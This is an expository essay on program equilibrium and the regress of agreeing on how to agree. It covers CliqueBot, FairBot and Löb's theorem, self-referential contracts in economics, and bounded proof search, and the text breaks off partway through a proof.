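# Does proof-based agreement between programs remove the need for a prior agreement on how to agree?

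## The problem of agreeing on how to agree, and games between programs that read each other's code

The theory of program equilibrium, a branch of game theory, studies games in which each player, instead of choosing an action directly, submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it acts. Such programs can cooperate where ordinary players would not, and some do so by proving theorems about each other. These results bear on an older problem about agreements. Two parties who want to cooperate must agree on how to do it. If they disagree about that, they seem to need a further procedure to settle the disagreement, and they may disagree about that procedure too. Researchers dispute whether programs that reason by proof avoid this problem or merely rely on an agreement that somebody made earlier.

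Suppose two companies separately train systems to negotiate for them, and the systems meet only after deployment. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study this situation with a small game. Each system picks B or S. If both pick B, the first company gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both pick S, each gets 2, and if the picks differ, neither gets anything. Let P be the procedure "choose the outcome with the largest total" and Q the procedure "choose the outcome in which the worse-off party does best". P selects B, with a total of 5 against 4. Q selects S, where the worse-off party gets 2 instead of 1. Both procedures are reasonable and neither favours a party by name, but the first company does better under P and the second under Q. If one system follows P and the other follows Q, their picks differ and both companies get nothing.

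Tossing a coin between the two outcomes is one more procedure that the companies would have to agree on. A fair coin gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, and there is a principled case for it because it maximises the product of their average payoffs. But the first company gets 1 less than under P, the second gets 0.5 less than under Q, and either could propose a weighted coin instead. Stastny and colleagues allow for this kind of disagreement in their definition of "higher-order norms", which are norms for handling a clash of norms and can also differ between the parties.

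Their experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond small tables. When they paired learning systems trained separately on different notions of fairness, cooperation fell sharply, while pairs trained on the same notion lost only a little. They then built a more flexible system that holds a set of acceptable notions and switches among them when it detects that its partner is following a different one. In the repeated version of the B-or-S game, this restored most of the lost cooperation, and coordination failed only where the two sets had no notion in common. The flexible system therefore still relied on an overlap that already existed. Its flexibility was also a disadvantage, because a system willing to accept either notion ends up with its partner's favourite whenever the partner will accept only one.

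### The regress of meta-protocols

Call a procedure for cooperating a *protocol*, and a procedure for choosing which protocol to use a *meta-protocol*. The difficulty then takes the form of an argument:

1. Two parties gain from cooperation only if they follow the same protocol, and more than one protocol would serve.
2. The parties rank the protocols differently, so they need a way of choosing among them.
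3. A way of choosing works only if both parties follow it. It is therefore a procedure in its own right, a meta-protocol.
4. More than one meta-protocol would serve, and because different meta-protocols favour different protocols, the parties rank the meta-protocols differently too.
5. They therefore need a way of choosing among meta-protocols, to which premises 3 and 4 apply again, and so on without end.

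The parties therefore either never begin to cooperate or, at some level, already share a procedure they did not use another procedure to choose. Since people and firms plainly do cooperate, the second possibility is the interesting one. It implies that every agreement rests on something the parties never agreed on.

Premise 4 is the easiest to doubt. Disagreement about protocols doesn't have to carry over to meta-protocols. Two companies that disagree over P and Q may both accept a fair coin, and the series then stops after one step. A defender of the argument will reply that their shared readiness to accept the coin is the kind of unchosen common ground that the conclusion describes. One can also doubt premise 3, because parties sometimes converge without following any procedure when one option stands out to all of them. Game theorists call such an option a *focal point*. Symmetric games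 tend to have one, but Stastny and colleagues point out that asymmetric games like the one above may not.

The argument does describe real disputes. *Bargaining with Mechanisms* gives the example of the Ontario government and the teachers' unions, who each called on the other to accept mediation during their 2019–2020 dispute but could not agree on the mediator.

Players who can make binding promises may still fail to agree, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) explain in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* using the game of Chicken. Each of two players either dares or swerves. If one dares and the other swerves, the one who dares gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both dare, both lose heavily. An enforceable agreement to toss a coin over who dares would give each player 3 on average. But if each expects the other to swerve anyway, each expects 5 without the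 agreement and sees no reason to sign. A player who doesn't expect this has a motive to claim it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld address this problem with *safe Pareto improvements*, commitments that leave every player better off however the original game would have gone. Several such improvements may be available, however, and the players must then settle on the same one. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) call this the "SPI selection problem" in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* and offer a partial solution.

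Economists study meta-protocols under the name meta-bargaining. A *bargaining solution* is a rule that picks one division of the gains from each bargaining problem, and meta-bargaining concerns what should happen when two parties support different rules. The model goes back to *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (van Damme, 1986). Each party names a solution and demands what that solution would give it. The mechanism then removes every division that gives a party more than it demanded, the parties apply their solutions to what is left, and the process repeats. The parties may name only solutions that satisfy four standard axioms, including symmetry and Pareto optimality (no other division would make one party better off without making the other worse off). According to the paper, of these solutions only the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains, is an equilibrium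 in every bargaining game.

Van Damme's mechanism may end the argument about fairness for two parties who accept it, but other mechanisms exist. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) found that van Damme's can produce wasteful outcomes and modified it. Anbarci and Yi (1992), in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, proposed a procedure that improves, stage by stage, the outcome the parties would get if talks broke down, until no gains remain. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, removed van Damme's restriction on which solutions the parties may name. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* contains the result most relevant to the regress. It modifies a mechanism due to Chun so that the only solution to survive as an equilibrium in every game is the egalitarian one, which gives priority to the party that gains least. In the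 game of the two companies, if they may toss coins, the Nash solution gives 3 and 1.5 and the egalitarian solution gives 2 and 2. The first company therefore has reason to favour van Damme's mechanism and the second has reason to favour the modified version of Chun's, as premise 4 predicts.

Engineers who build meta-protocols for software stop the regress by fixing some of the rules in advance. *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (Chang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a layer in which one AI agent sends another a request in ordinary language with a list of candidate protocols. The receiving agent accepts one, refuses, or proposes its own, and the exchange continues until they agree or the negotiation fails. This layer sits on top of a fixed one for identity and encryption, and the agents must also know what a request is and how to answer it. A similar system called Agora lets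 agents move from free conversation to written specifications, but according to *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a minimal message contract still governs every interaction. This approach is sensible in practice, but it leaves open whether two parties with no common designer could do without the fixed part.

### Games between programs

The hope that they could comes from work on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without communicating, and receive these payoffs:

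| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 each | you 0, other 5 |
| **You defect** | you 5, other 0 | 1 each |

Defecting gives a player 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects, so it is better whatever the other does. If both players reason this way, they defect and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 each from cooperating. Unlike the game of the two companies, this game has one obvious cooperative outcome, and the difficulty is reaching it safely.

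In a *program game*, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action directly. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs an action. If the players submit programs p₁ and p₂, the first plays p₁(p₂), the second plays p₂(p₁), and the payoffs come from the original table. The theory normally assumes that every program eventually halts with an answer. A program may use the other's code in any way. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview with Filan, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld gives the example of a program that cooperates if the fifth character of the other's code is an "a". A *program equilibrium* is a set of submitted programs from which no player can gain by changing only their own program.

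Always defecting is still an equilibrium in this new game, but it is no longer the only one. McAfee in 1984, Howard in 1988 and Tennenholtz in 2004 each described essentially the same program, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. (A standard programming trick lets a program refer to its own text.) LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues named it CliqueBot in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*. If your opponent submits CliqueBot, you get 3 by submitting it too and at most 1 by submitting anything else, because CliqueBot then defects. So when both submit it, neither player gains by switching. CliqueBot is also *unexploitable*, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

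Its weakness is that the programs must be identical to the last character. In Oesterheld's example, a single extra space in one player's file is enough to make them defect. They also defect if one player writes "if the programs are the same, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate", even though the two rules mean the same thing. LaVictoire and colleagues observe that even the inventors' own programs would have defected against each other, because Howard wrote his in the programming language BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory.

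One could give the program a list of acceptable opponents, but then the programmers must foresee one another's programs. The players must therefore coordinate before the game starts, by some means other than exchanging code. If they can talk beforehand, they can agree on a text, but they may disagree about which one, because programs that compare code can support many bargains besides mutual cooperation. In one of Oesterheld's examples, one player always cooperates, the other cooperates only 60 per cent of the time, and each program punishes any departure by defecting. With the payoffs above, the players would average 1.8 and 3.8. Both would do better than the 1 they would get from mutual defection, so this lopsided bargain is also stable. CliqueBot can enforce an agreement between two people but doesn't help them reach one.

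### Proof in place of comparison

Most research since Tennenholtz has looked for programs that respond to what the opponent will do, regardless of how its code is written. In one approach, each program searches for a proof about the other's behaviour, which requires some concepts from logic.

A *formal system* is a fixed language together with axioms and rules of inference. A proof in the system is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules, so a machine can check a proof line by line from the symbols alone. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic, or PA, whose axioms describe the whole numbers with addition and multiplication. PA can be used to reason about software because a program is a string of symbols, which can be coded as a number, and a claim about what the program outputs then becomes a claim about numbers. Proofs are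 strings too, so PA can also express claims about its own proofs. Logicians write □φ for the statement, made inside the system, that φ has a proof in that system.

Being provable is not quite the same as being true. A system is *sound* if everything it proves is true. Mathematicians generally take PA to be sound, but PA itself cannot establish this. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. LaVictoire and colleagues give an example with DefectBot, the program that always defects. PA proves that DefectBot defects, but it cannot prove the true statement "PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates", because that would amount to proving that PA never contradicts itself. Adding the consistency of PA as an axiom gives a system called PA+1, which does prove the statement. Adding the consistency of PA+1 gives PA+2, and so on up to PA+n,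 where n is the *proof level*.

A program that cooperates only when it has proved that its opponent cooperates cannot be exploited if its formal system is sound. If the system could prove false statements, the program might find a proof that a defector cooperates, and then cooperate with the defector.

### Two different regresses

A simpler approach than proof is a program that runs its opponent's code and copies the opponent's move. This program defects against DefectBot, as it should, but it never finishes against a copy of itself, because each copy runs the other, which runs the first again, without end. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) mentions this loop as an obstacle to simulation before introducing FairBot, a program that cooperates exactly when it proves that its opponent cooperates with it. FairBot escapes the loop by way of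 a result called Löb's theorem.

This loop is a *regress of mutual prediction*. It is easy to confuse with the regress of meta-protocols because both have an "I will if you will" at every step. The regress of mutual prediction arises between existing programs and concerns what they will output, while the regress of meta-protocols arises between the people who have yet to write them and concerns which programs to write. Either can occur without the other. CliqueBot compares two texts and stops, so it never enters a loop of prediction, but its programmers still have to agree on the text. If two programmers instead signed a contract to submit the same simulating program, they would have nothing left to agree on, but their programs would run forever.

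DiGiovanni and colleagues describe a program game in which agreement fails even though the programs are easy to predict. Two people delegate the choice of a meeting time to AI assistants. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and neither person gets anything. Each person thinks the other will probably submit a program that gives in to a flat demand, so each submits the flat demand "always my slot". Both programs halt immediately, but the meeting doesn't happen because each person guessed wrong about what the other would submit. A theorem guaranteeing that programs reach an answer when they reason about each other would have helped only if it also gave these two people a reason to write programs it applies to.

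Those who think proof removes the need for a prior agreement can point out that two FairBots cooperate even when their programmers worked separately, used different programming languages and coordinated only by exchanging code. Their opponents answer that programmers who rely on the same proof system, read code in the same way and write the same type of program have already agreed on a procedure, even if they never discussed it.

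## Contracts that refer to each other: what economic theory shows

The regress of mutual prediction also arises between contracts. A firm may want its promise to depend on a rival's promise, which in turn depends on the firm's. Peters and Szentes (2009), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, show how to write such promises as finite texts with definite consequences. In their work, a contract is a text that one player commits to alone, and it limits that player's own actions depending on the texts the other players submit, so it plays the same role as the program in a program game.

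### Promises that leave the outcome open

Suppose firm A announces that it will charge a high price if firm B does, and will otherwise sell at cost. If A announces this first and B believes it, B does best to charge the high price. If the firms announce at the same time, however, B can't just commit to the high price whatever A does, because A would then do better to drop its promise and charge slightly less. B therefore needs its own promise to deter A, and the natural choice is the same promise A made. But these two promises are consistent both with both firms charging the high price and with both selling at cost, so even though they are binding, they don't determine what either firm will charge.

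With other pairs of promises, no outcome satisfies both. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, imagine two retailers who each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. Each price would have to be $50 below the other, which is impossible.

An outside mediator could choose an outcome in these cases. Peters and Szentes reject this remedy because the contracts were meant to let the players manage without a central authority. A mediator would also bring back the regress of meta-protocols, since the firms would have to agree on who mediates.

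A rule written in advance can sometimes take the mediator's place. In *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, Bastianello and Ismail (2021) let each player submit a list of responses to the others' possible actions. A combination of actions counts as an agreement if it fits every list and no player prefers another combination that also fits. If no combination qualifies, everyone gets zero. Under this rule, two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma who each promise to match the other's move will cooperate, because both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The same promises fail in the game of the two companies, because two combinations fit the lists and the companies disagree about which is better. Neither combination counts, so both companies get nothing. The rule removes the ambiguity only where the parties' interests already agree, and they must still accept the rule beforehand.

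Lawyers meet a related difficulty when the parties to a contract sign separate copies. If one party signs "I accept these terms provided that you sign them" and the other then signs the terms, both have accepted. But van der Meyden (2020), in *A Formal Treatment of Contract Signature*, uses a logic designed for such cases to show that no agreement follows if the parties merely sign symmetric conditional promises. The parties can reach agreement by including a clause found in many real contracts, "This contract may be signed in counterparts", which van der Meyden treats as a statement in the contract about the contract itself.

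Peters and Szentes introduce self-reference with an example from tax law. Pennsylvania exempts people who work there but live in another state if their home state has a "reciprocal" agreement. Suppose two states face a Prisoner's Dilemma over whether to exempt each other's residents. If state B exempts A's residents unconditionally, A has no reason to exempt B's. B needs a law like A's that exempts the residents of states with reciprocal laws. A reciprocal law is then one that exempts the residents of any state with a reciprocal law, so the definition is circular.

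One simple fix is to add the word to the list of allowed contracts. Each state may then choose any fixed tax rate or a special item *r*, and the modeller stipulates that two states that choose *r* exempt each other. This makes mutual exemption an equilibrium, but Peters and Szentes object that the modeller has written the desired result into the list. The list also omits contracts that ought to qualify, such as a law that exempts any state that exempts any state that exempts any state, and so on forever. One special word is also not enough for every bargain. If A is to grant a full exemption and B a partial one, the states need two words, each defined in terms of the other, and more complicated bargains need even more.

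### A contract that describes itself

Peters and Szentes instead fix a language that can express statements of arithmetic, and let players submit any contract it can define. Each text in this language, like a program, can be coded as a unique number, called its Gödel code. A contract can therefore be a rule that takes the code of the other player's contract and returns an action.

A contract can't always refer to itself simply by including its own code. Suppose a contract says "cooperate if the other contract has code *n*, otherwise defect", where *n* is meant to be the code of this very contract. Changing *n* changes the text and therefore its code, so there may be no *n* that equals the code of the contract containing it.

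The solution is to start from a text with a blank in it, which logicians call a free variable. "*x* is less than 4" is such a text, and it becomes true or false only when a number replaces *x*. Let F be the following text:

*Find the text whose code is x, and put the number x into its blank. If the other player's contract has the same code as the result, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

In symbols, if [t] is the code of a text t and ⟨x⟩ is the text with code x, then F prescribes cooperation against a contract with code n exactly when n = [⟨x⟩(x)]. F is not yet a contract, because of its blank, but it is a finite text and so has a code. Suppose the code is 700 (the real number would be enormous). Putting 700 into the blank gives a contract, F(700), which a player or a judge would carry out like this:

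1. Find the text whose code is 700. This is F.
2. Put 700 into its blank. The result is F(700), the contract itself.
3. Compare the code of F(700) with the code of the other player's contract. Cooperate if they are the same, and otherwise defect.

F(700) cooperates only with a copy of itself, although it doesn't contain its own code. The number it contains is the code of the text with the blank still unfilled. F(700) is CliqueBot written as a contract, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium for the same reason.

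F(700) replaces the endless chain "I exempt you if you exempt me if I exempt you..." with a finite text. It covers every level of the chain at once by requiring the other contract to impose the same condition that F(700) imposes.

The method also works when the two contracts differ. Szentes (2015), in *Contractible contracts in common agency problems*, gives the example of two firms with similar products and a consumer who values one product at 9 and the other at 8.5. Only the consumer knows which product they prefer. Each firm starts from a text with two blanks and fills them with the codes of both firms' texts, so that each finished contract can describe the other. If both firms submit the expected contracts, the consumer buys the preferred product for 9. If one firm submits anything else, the other charges 0. Together the firms earn 9, compared with at most 2 under ordinary price competition.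 Szentes concludes that the law should forbid contracts of this kind because the firms' gains from cooperating come at the consumer's expense.

Earlier work tried to handle the regress by describing the whole hierarchy of conditions. In 1971 Nigel Howard (not the Howard who wrote a version of CliqueBot) constructed an infinite hierarchy of response rules, each level reacting to the one below. According to Kalai and colleagues, it found few applications, perhaps because it was so complex. The problem returned in the study of competing mechanisms, where a *mechanism* is a seller's rule for turning customers' messages into prices and sales. A seller may want to learn a rival's rule from customers. Peters's survey *Competing Mechanisms* explains that the customer must then report whether the rival's rule depends on the first seller's rule, whether it depends on how the first seller's rule depends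 on the rival's, and so on. In 1999 Epstein and Peters found a way to express all this as a sequence of payoffs, but Peters considers the resulting messages too complicated to use. A self-referential contract doesn't need to describe the hierarchy, because it only has to recognise the text it expects.

### Which outcomes the contracts can support

Peters and Szentes prove a *folk theorem* for players who know one another's payoffs. A folk theorem shows that a wide range of outcomes can be stable. In this one, a combination of actions can be the outcome of an equilibrium in contracts if and only if it gives every player at least their *minmax value*. This is the most a player can get by responding to the others when they have chosen their actions to keep that player's payoff as low as possible.

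To support such an outcome, each player submits a contract that prescribes their part in it as long as the other contracts are the expected ones. If exactly one player submits a different contract, the others' contracts prescribe actions that hold that player to their minmax value. No player can get less than this value in equilibrium, because any player can submit a contract that leaves every action open and then choose after reading the others' contracts.

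In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the minmax value is 1 for each player, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both pass the test. In the game of the two companies, the minmax value is 2 for the first company and 1 for the second, and the outcome passes whether both companies pick B or both pick S. Contracts can therefore enforce either procedure P or procedure Q but, like CliqueBot, they don't help the companies choose between the two.

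Contracts can also replace an outside party who tosses a coin. Kalai and colleagues describe two people who both want a single indivisible item. Each submits a sealed 1 or 2, under a contract that gives the item to the first person if the numbers match and to the second if they differ. Either person can guarantee even odds by picking a number at random, whatever the other does. But as in the game of Chicken, one of them may refuse to sign.

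The theorem weakens when players have private information. In one of Peters and Szentes's examples, one player knows which of two equally likely situations holds and the other doesn't. A central planner could ask the informed player and then tell both what to do, giving each a payoff of 3. The uninformed player would accept, since playing without the planner yields only 2.5 on average. With contracts, the uninformed player can take the right action in each situation only if the informed player's contract reveals the situation. But then the uninformed player can submit a contract that leaves their action open, read the other contract, and use that information to choose. This yields at least 19/6, slightly more than 3, even against the harshest punishment, so contracts cannot reproduce the planner's outcome.

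In the version published in *Econometrica*, Peters and Szentes (2012) state that contracts usually support fewer outcomes than a central planner can. But according to the 2009 version, contracts can support every outcome the planner can if no player's payoff depends on what others privately know and the players' private information is statistically independent.

### What the players share before they write

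The players don't need to agree on a coding scheme in advance, because a player can write the method for computing codes into the contract. Even a judge who has never heard of Gödel codes can then work them out. Peters and Szentes say that the others will understand such a contract as long as they agree on the language in which it is written. The contract cannot supply the language in the same way, because the reader would have to understand the language of any dictionary it included. Van der Meyden's logic also assumes a shared language, since the meanings of terms are common knowledge among the parties.

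Enforcement also comes from outside. Peters and Szentes assume a legal system that provides redress when someone breaks a contract. In a program game, whatever runs the programs and carries out their outputs does this job. Peters and Szentes also have to deal with the many finite texts that are nonsense. F(700) defects in response to nonsense, but someone must still decide what happens to the player who submitted it.

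Like CliqueBot, F(700) does not cooperate with a reworded copy of itself. Peters and Szentes point out that their language can also express a more tolerant contract, which cooperates with any text that defines the same function as a given contract. They count this as an advantage over programs, because no program can decide in every case whether two programs compute the same function. The advantage is mostly theoretical, because a court enforcing the tolerant contract would also have to decide whether two texts define the same function, and no mechanical method can always do that.

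Related papers fix even more in advance. Celik and Peters (2014), in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, say that Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, and Kalai and colleagues both avoid an infinite regress by restricting the contracts that players may use. In one example from Kalai and colleagues, each spouse in a divorce can hire a flexible lawyer or a tough one, and flexible lawyers cooperate only with other flexible lawyers. Both spouses do well to hire flexible lawyers, and the divorce goes smoothly. But both types of lawyer are available and can recognise each other from the start. In the retailers' case, Kalai and colleagues have the newspaper or some legal body reject advertisements that don't determine a price.

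Players who share a language and a court must still submit contracts that fit together. Kalai and colleagues compare the players to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contract forms, who have a deal only if both sign the same form. They find it hard to imagine the buyer and seller choosing the same form without communicating, but fairly likely if the two can talk first, even if nothing they say is binding. That is plausible for a house sale, but talking first would return the two companies to their dispute over P and Q.

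Kalai and colleagues also suggest that commitment devices come either from an outside body or from the players, who develop them along with a vocabulary for expressing them. Xiong's preliminary paper *Commitment Design* (2018) explores the first possibility. A planner who doesn't know which game the players face makes them propose and vote on commitments in rounds. A unanimous vote makes the commitments binding, and a heavy penalty deters anyone from breaking them. Xiong proves that, with enough rounds, this procedure has an efficient equilibrium in every game of a broad class. The players don't have to agree on the procedure because the planner imposes it.

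Peters and Szentes don't address the second possibility. They prove that a finite text is enough to stop the regress of mutual prediction when the players already share a language. No contract written in that language can settle how the players came to share it, because that depends on their history.

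## How Löb's theorem lets two programs reach cooperation

The contract F(700) cooperates only with one particular text. FairBot can cooperate with programs its author never saw, because its rule is "cooperate if there is a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates; otherwise, defect".

FairBot can easily find a short proof that a program that always cooperates will cooperate with it. Two FairBots with a very large limit on the length of proofs also cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it has a proof that the other does, and neither contains an instruction to go first. They cooperate because of a theorem that the logician M. H. Löb published in 1955. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, describes asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two such FairBots would do. All of them either predicted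 defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation, such as that the programs would cooperate because it would be better to.

### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem concerns statements of the form □φ→φ, which means "if φ has a proof in PA, then φ". For any φ, if PA proves □φ→φ, then PA proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves □φ→φ only when it proves φ, even though anyone who trusts PA believes □φ→φ for every φ. When φ is "0 = 1", the statement reads "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, this means that 0 = 1 has no proof, which is the consistency of PA. If PA proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is therefore a special case of Löb's, as Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety*.

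In that example the theorem is a limitation. It becomes useful when □φ→φ holds for some reason other than the reliability of PA. A programmer can ensure this by writing code that makes φ true whenever φ has a proof.

The proof of the theorem uses three facts about □:

- If PA proves φ, then PA also proves □φ, because PA can check a finite proof.
- PA proves □(φ→ψ)→(□φ→□ψ), because joining a proof of φ→ψ to a proof of φ gives a proof of ψ.
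- PA proves □φ→□□φ, which is the first fact stated inside PA.

It also uses a sentence Ψ that means "if this sentence has a proof, then φ". The method that produced F(700), filling a blank in a text with the text's own code, produces such a sentence too, and PA proves that Ψ is equivalent to □Ψ→φ. Now suppose PA proves □φ→φ. Then PA proves each of these lines:

1. □Ψ→□(□Ψ→φ), because Ψ implies □Ψ→φ, so a proof of Ψ extends to a proof of □Ψ→φ.
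2. □Ψ→(□□Ψ→□φ), by the rule for joining proofs.
3. □Ψ→□φ, because □Ψ already gives □□Ψ.
4. □Ψ→φ, by the assumption □φ→φ.
5. Ψ, because line 4 is equivalent to Ψ.
6. □Ψ, because PA has just proved Ψ.
7. φ, from lines 4 and 6.

### Two separately written FairBots

If the two FairBots are identical, proving that they cooperate takes one application of Löb's theorem. Let φ be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". The code guarantees □φ→φ, so PA proves φ. But Barasz and colleagues regard the programs being identical here as an accident, and they give a longer proof that doesn't rely on it.

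Suppose two programmers write FairBot₁ and FairBot₂ in different languages. Let A be the statement "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B the statement "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". PA proves the following:

1. □A→B and □B→A. This comes from reading the code. FairBot₂ cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot₁ does, and the reverse.
2. (□A∧□B)→(A∧B), which combines the two halves of line 1.
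3. □(A∧B)→(□A∧□B), because anyone with a proof that both programs cooperate also has a proof that each one does.
4. □(A∧B)→(A∧B), from lines 3 and 2.
5. A∧B, by Löb's theorem, with A∧B in the place of φ.

So PA contains a proof that both programs cooperate. Each FairBot finds the proof that the other cooperates, and therefore cooperates itself.

Only line 1 concerns the programs, and it requires only that each program cooperate if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates. Variable names and the way the search is arranged make no difference. A program that cooperates unconditionally also satisfies line 1. FairBot differs from that program because its rule adds "otherwise, defect", which protects it from exploitation but is never used in the proof of cooperation.

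Vladimir Slepnev first proved that FairBot cooperates with itself, in an unpublished 2012 draft. Barasz and colleagues and LaVictoire and colleagues published the result in 2014 with Slepnev's permission. In their abstract, LaVictoire and colleagues make the claim that matters most for the regress of meta-protocols, that such programs cooperate "without any prior coordination of this sort". The coordination they mean is making the programs identical or nearly identical, as earlier constructions required.

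The theorem supports the claim that Howard's and McAfee's programs would have cooperated with each other if both had been FairBots instead of CliqueBots. This is narrower than the claim that programs can cooperate without any prior coordination, which LaVictoire and colleagues do not make. They ask whether their results imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and answer "no, not yet", mainly because the programs exchange code with perfect reliability and may need impossibly long computations.

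### Why they don't defect

The two firms that each promised to match the other's high price could keep their promises under two outcomes, and FairBots seem to be in the same position. The argument that both could defect has no obvious flaw. If they do, neither "A" nor "B" is true, so a sound system contains no proof of either, and both programs defect as their code requires.

Each firm's promise depends on what the other firm does. This gives the condition "A if and only if B", which two outcomes satisfy. Each FairBot's action instead depends on what PA can prove about the other FairBot, which gives the conditions A↔□B and B↔□A. Only one outcome satisfies both, and we can find it with a Kripke model, a tool from modal logic.

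The model consists of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. A statement may be true in some worlds and false in others, and □φ is true in a world exactly when φ is true in every world with a lower number. No world has a number lower than 0, so in world 0 □φ is true for every φ, even a false one. World 0 represents a situation in which PA is inconsistent and therefore proves everything. In world 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not. In world 2, PA+1 is consistent but PA+2 is not, and so on. If PA is sound, all these systems are consistent, so none of these situations is the real one. But a statement about programs like FairBot has the same truth value in all worlds above some number, and that is its real truth value. PA proves such a statement exactly when it is true in every world.

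With two FairBots, □A and □B are both true in world 0, so both programs cooperate. The only world below world 1 is world 0, where both cooperate, so □A and □B are true in world 1 and both cooperate again. The same reasoning applies in every later world. Mutual defection cannot occur in any world, because a defection would require another defection in a lower world, and world 0 has none.

The mirror image of FairBot's rule is "cooperate unless there is a proof that the opponent defects". Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call a program with this rule CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". When two CUPODs meet, both defect, even though the rule seems kinder than FairBot's because it cooperates by default. If its formal system is sound, a CUPOD never defects against a cooperator. In world 0 everything has a proof, including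 the statement that the opponent defects, so both defect. In world 1 the only lower world is world 0, where both defect, so that statement has a proof again and both defect. The same reasoning applies to every higher world.

The table gives the moves in four matches, with the first program's move first, C for cooperate and D for defect.

| World | FairBot, FairBot | CUPOD, CUPOD | FairBot, DefectBot | FairBot, CUPOD |
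|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C, C | D, D | C, D | C, D |
| 1 | C, C | D, D | D, D | D, C |
| 2 | C, C | D, D | D, D | D, C |
| all later | C, C | D, D | D, D | D, C |

In the DefectBot column, the statement that FairBot defects against DefectBot is false in world 0 and true from world 1 upward, so PA+1 can prove it and PA cannot.

Barasz and colleagues trace the FairBots' cooperation to the "positive criterion for action". FairBot needs a proof to cooperate and defects by default, while CUPOD needs a proof to defect and cooperates by default. Löb's theorem leads to whichever action requires the proof, whether that is cooperation or defection, so the programmers choose the outcome when they decide which action will need a proof.

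A program's *template* is the general rule it follows, regardless of how its author coded it. "Cooperate if there is a proof that the opponent cooperates" is one template, and "cooperate unless there is a proof that it defects" is another. Once the templates are fixed, they determine the outcome, by a standard theorem about *modal fixed points*. Suppose φ(p) is a condition in which the statement p appears only inside □. If PA proves that ψ is equivalent to φ(ψ) and that ψ′ is equivalent to φ(ψ′), then PA proves that ψ and ψ′ are equivalent. The table shows why. What happens in a world depends only on the worlds below it, so starting from world 0, each row can be filled in only one way. Uniqueness can fail if p appears outside □. For example, both truth values satisfy "p if and only if p".

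Barasz and colleagues apply the theorem to *modal agents*, programs whose action depends only on what can be proved about their opponent's behaviour. FairBot and the unlimited form of CUPOD are modal agents. CliqueBot is not, because it treats two programs differently even if they behave identically. Barasz and colleagues show that the outcome of a match between two modal agents depends only on their templates, and they wrote software that computes it.

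This fully resolves the regress of mutual prediction. The programs don't need a convention for choosing between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, because their templates allow only one of these outcomes.

### Why a short proof exists

A FairBot that searched every proof in PA would run forever if there was no proof to find, so it would never defect. Critch's version therefore searches only proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds no proof that its opponent cooperates. Critch and colleagues call it DUPOC(k), for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

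The limit makes the circle look worse. In talks to a total of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, Critch and colleagues asked what DUPOC(k) does against itself, and around 95 per cent guessed that the search would reach its limit and the program would defect. They describe three mistaken ways of thinking about this kind of circle. One is to work up from smaller values of k, as one might in a repeated game, but DUPOC(k) searches only for a proof about a program with the same k. Another is to treat cooperation and defection as both possible, although a program with no randomness that always halts has only one output. The most common is to think that proving the other program cooperates would require proving that it proves that the first cooperates, and so on, until the proof exceeded any limit.

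A proof can use the general fact that the other program's search finds any suitable proof of at most k characters, so it doesn't have to reproduce that search. Cooperation then follows from Critch's *bounded Löb theorem*. Write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most k characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate". If the formal system proves □ₖp(k)→p(k) for all k above some point, then it proves p(k) for all k above some threshold. DUPOC's code supplies the condition, just as FairBot's did.

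The proof follows the seven lines given earlier but keeps count of the characters. This time let Ψ(k) be the sentence "if this sentence has a proof of at most √k characters, then the two copies cooperate". (Other functions would do in place of the square root, as long as they grow faster than the logarithm of k and slowly enough compared with k.) The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose Ψ(k) has a proof of at most √k characters. The system can check that proof, and a written record of the check is itself a proof that Ψ(k) has such a proof. Critch expects the record to be longer than the original by no more than a constant factor in a well-designed system.
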